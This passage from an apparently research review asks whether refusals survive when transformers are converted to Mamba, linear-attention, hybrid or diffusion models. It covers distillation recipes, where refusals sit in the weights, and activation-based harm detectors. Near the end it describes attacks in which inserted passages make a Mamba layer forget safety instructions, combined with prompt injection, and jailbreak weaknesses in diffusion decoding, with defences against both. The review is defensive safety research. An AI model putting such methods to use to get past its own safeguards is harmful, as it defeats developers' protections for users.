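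| Step | Weights trained | What the student matches | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query and key weights in the KDA layers | Outputs of the attention layers they replace | Educational web text in English and Chinese |
| 2 | All weights in the KDA layers | Outputs of the attention layers they replace | The same |
| 3 | Everything except the kept attention layers and the embeddings | The teacher's token probabilities | The same |
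| 4 | As in step 3 | The teacher's token probabilities, on answers only | Instructions with answers written by Qwen3 models |

The first two steps train each new layer separately. Small errors build up when the layers run one after another, so the last two steps correct them by logit distillation through the whole model. The copied MLPs change only in those last two steps.

Other conversions are similar. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual recipe as matching each replaced layer's output and then the teacher's next-token probabilities. It converts two larger models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, by replacing 75% of their attention layers. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) changes only the attention and keeps the rest of each layer. It first converts the transformer to linear attention, because distilling a transformer straight into Mamba often fails to preserve the teacher's performance.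 *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) combines a recurrent layer with attention over a short window of recent tokens.

Kostelec and colleagues don't attack the student or deliberately include harmful prompts at any step of their recipe. Their instruction data may contain a few harmful requests, but the recipe doesn't depend on them. In the terms used for image classifiers, this is clean distillation with extra matching inside the network. The new layers learn to imitate the old ones on educational web pages, which does little to constrain their response to a jailbreak.

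The choice of which attention layers to keep has the same limitation. Kostelec and colleagues start from a student with no full attention, then restore the teacher's layers one at a time, keeping the combinations that best predict three kinds of text: a synthetic memory task, Chinese exam questions and educational web pages. If a layer matters for refusing harmful requests but not for predicting any of these texts, the search does not favor keeping it.

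### What a conversion is known to lose

Kostelec and colleagues' main finding is that the usual tests miss much of the damage. Many papers score a converted model by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a multiple-choice question than to the wrong ones. By that measure, QRWKV6, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers converted from Qwen2.5, is on average 0.2 points behind its teacher on four benchmarks. When both models have to write out their answers, it is 20.8 points behind. On GSM8K's maths problems, its accuracy is 17.4%, compared with 90.2% for its teacher.

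This matters for refusals because a converted model might still give "Sorry" a high probability as the first word of its answer and then fail to complete the refusal. Poor writing can also make a model look safer than it is, since a judge may not count a garbled answer to a harmful request as unsafe. A fair comparison would have to report incoherent answers separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for the students of o1-mini.

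The next table gives results for Kostelec and colleagues' own students when they write out their answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Maths (GSM8K) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-0.6B | 46.1% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| Hybrid, 7 attention layers kept | 40.3% | 34.5% | 46.7% |
| No attention layers kept | 29.4% | 22.8% | 34.7% |

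The hybrid keeps most of its teacher's knowledge but only 60% of the teacher's accuracy in maths. It keeps 58% on a test of long texts, which the conversion had not prepared it for because the training sequences were at most 4,096 tokens. This is some evidence that behaviour outside the conversion data suffers most, but it's weak evidence about refusals, because a fixed-size memory makes long texts harder anyway.

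Two choices that improved general ability might also help preserve refusals. Freezing the kept attention layers during instruction training raised accuracy on written answers by 5.2 points on average, which Kostelec and colleagues attribute to less overwriting of what the teacher had learned. The choice of instruction data had a larger effect. Average accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 46.9% across six datasets, and the best dataset contained answers from the teacher's own model family. König and colleagues' control students trained on answers from an unaltered copy of the same assistant and lost very few refusals. But the benchmarks that Kostelec and colleagues list cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and long texts, not refusals.

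No published study appears to have run the same jailbreaks on a language model before and after conversion. The nearest experiment is in *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which converts a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to KDA to find out what the conversion damages. It tests the model on multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears, while one that has lost the knowledge should fail in every order. The paper also reports evidence that "persona alignment", training a model to present a consistent identity, can survive conversion with almost no extra effort. However, this training seems to have taken place after the conversion. If so, the result shows that a converted model can learn a persona, not that it kept one, and refusal is a different behaviour in any case.

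### Do the copied weights contain the refusals?

Without a direct test, the best available clue is which parts of the original model its refusals depend on. A conversion copies those parts if they are mainly MLPs and replaces them if they are attention layers.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this by copying some of the weights of RealSafe-R1-7B into the model it was made from, one of DeepSeek's distilled models. RealSafe had received extra training on about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. They tested with 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refuses and the original model answers, and 100 harmless prompts chosen to reveal excessive refusals.

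| Weights copied from RealSafe | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| All MLP weights | 61 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| MLP weights in six of seven blocks | 64 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred far more of the refusals, including the unwanted ones, than copying the attention weights. The same was true in a second pair of models, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets of 30 harmful requests, copying the MLPs produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, while copying attention produced 5, 0 and 0. Some of the difference may be because the MLPs in these models have several times as many weights as the attention layers.

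*C-ΔΘ* (2026) also traces refusals mainly to the MLPs, specifically to the weights that compute their output, but it locates them at different depths. Zong and colleagues found that layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect of any single block, while *C-ΔΘ* finds the relevant weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with little in between. A conversion that copies every MLP includes the relevant layers in either case.

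The transplant is a rough model of conversion, since it combines a hardened model's MLPs with attention layers that lack its safety training. In the transplant, 39 of 100 refusals disappeared even though the MLP weights were unchanged. A real conversion might preserve more refusals, because it trains the new layers to imitate the hardened model's own attention. It might also preserve fewer, because the new layers have a different design and imitate that attention imperfectly, whereas the transplant used working attention layers that had developed alongside very similar MLPs. The test also used plain requests, so it doesn't show which parts of RealSafe make it resist jailbreaks.

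Evidence pointing the other way comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which move information between tokens independently. For 50 harmful requests, they scored each head by how strongly its output pointed along the model's refusal direction. In four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, switching off even a moderate number of the highest-scoring heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a dangerous request it had previously refused after 50 of its 1,024 heads were switched off. Jailbreak prompts also produced lower scores in the most important heads than the plain requests did, so these heads may matter for jailbreak resistance.

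The two findings are compatible because the experiments test different things. Switching heads off shows that a model needs them to refuse, while a transplant shows which weights are enough to add refusals to a model whose attention already works. Perhaps attention carries signs of harm from the request to the start of the answer, and the MLPs turn those signs into a refusal. An untrained model's attention may already carry them well enough, which would explain why new MLPs were sufficient in most cases.

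If this account is right, the copied MLPs preserve a converted model's refusals only as long as the new layers give them signals like those they received in the original model. That seems fairly likely for a plain harmful request, which resembles ordinary text about the same subject. It seems less likely for a jailbreak, because jailbreaks are often long, oddly worded and unlike educational web pages. The last two steps of Kostelec and colleagues' conversion could also weaken the MLPs' own contribution, because those steps retrain the MLP weights on data chosen without regard to refusals.

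The newer architectures appear capable of refusing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared transformers with a Mamba model, a recurrent model called RWKV-6 and a hybrid, all trained separately rather than converted from one another. After a rotation aligned the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of the Mamba model, Llama's refusal direction controlled refusals in Mamba about as strongly as Mamba's own direction did. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6. Researchers had to measure the direction at different places inside each layer depending on the architecture.

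For a developer, this matters mostly for tools that monitor a model's activations for signs of harm. Such a tool would need refitting after a conversion, but perhaps not rebuilding. Bosco and Srinivasan carried a detector over from Llama to Mamba using only a few labelled examples. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for a detector built from the same examples alone. They also tried strengthening the refusal direction whenever a detector flagged a prompt, but this defence worked no better than returning a fixed refusal.

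### Weaknesses that the teacher didn't have

A conversion could preserve every refusal and still leave the student open to attacks that its teacher never faced. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, whereas a Mamba layer has only what remains in its fixed-size memory. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes attacks that exploit this difference. Certain short passages make the values in the memory shrink rapidly, so the model loses information it read earlier. If that information included the developer's safety instructions, the model could no longer follow them.

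Hybrids' remaining attention layers partly protect them. Le Mercier and colleagues rate hybrids as hardly vulnerable to these passages alone, but also report that such passages made Jamba, a commercial hybrid, fail at retrieving information. They rate the danger as high for hybrids and medium for transformers when an attacker combines the passages with prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document the model reads. These ratings are qualitative and cover injected instructions, not requests for harmful content. A teacher's resistance to injection therefore doesn't reliably predict the resistance of a hybrid converted from it.

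The proposed defence is a separate detector that scans documents before the main model reads them. It uses a Mamba model's internal activations, which change sharply at the harmful passages. On 2,483 résumés with passages inserted for the test, the detector scored 99.3% on F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. The score fell to 91.6% on kinds of passage absent from the detector's training. Like other filters outside the model, the detector has to be installed separately, whatever the conversion preserves.

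An ordinary assistant is autoregressive, meaning it produces one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at each step, in any order. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, found two weaknesses in this process. First, the model normally keeps the tokens it is most confident about at each step, and under a jailbreak these tend to belong to a compliant answer even when words of refusal are also likely. Second, the tokens it keeps early shape the rest of the answer. When the researchers fixed the first word as "Sorry", the attack succeeded less often, and the effect was larger the earlier they did it.

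The defence adds randomness to the early token choices, so that a refusal is more likely to survive, and checks each finished block of text for signs that a jailbreak has distorted the model's response. Across four diffusion models and six attacks, it lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% without further training. This suggests that the models had considerable resistance that the usual way of choosing tokens didn't bring out.

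Some developers convert autoregressive models into diffusion models. Dream 7B, for example, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The conversion can keep almost all the weights, including those for attention, but each position can now use the text after it as well as the text before it. An autoregressive model's refusals usually depend on its first few words, which it chooses before any others. A diffusion model may settle a later part of the answer first, which the original safety training never covered. Li, Nie and colleagues analyzed LLaDA in detail, but its developers trained it as a diffusion model from the start, so their analysis doesn't show how many refusals survive conversion.
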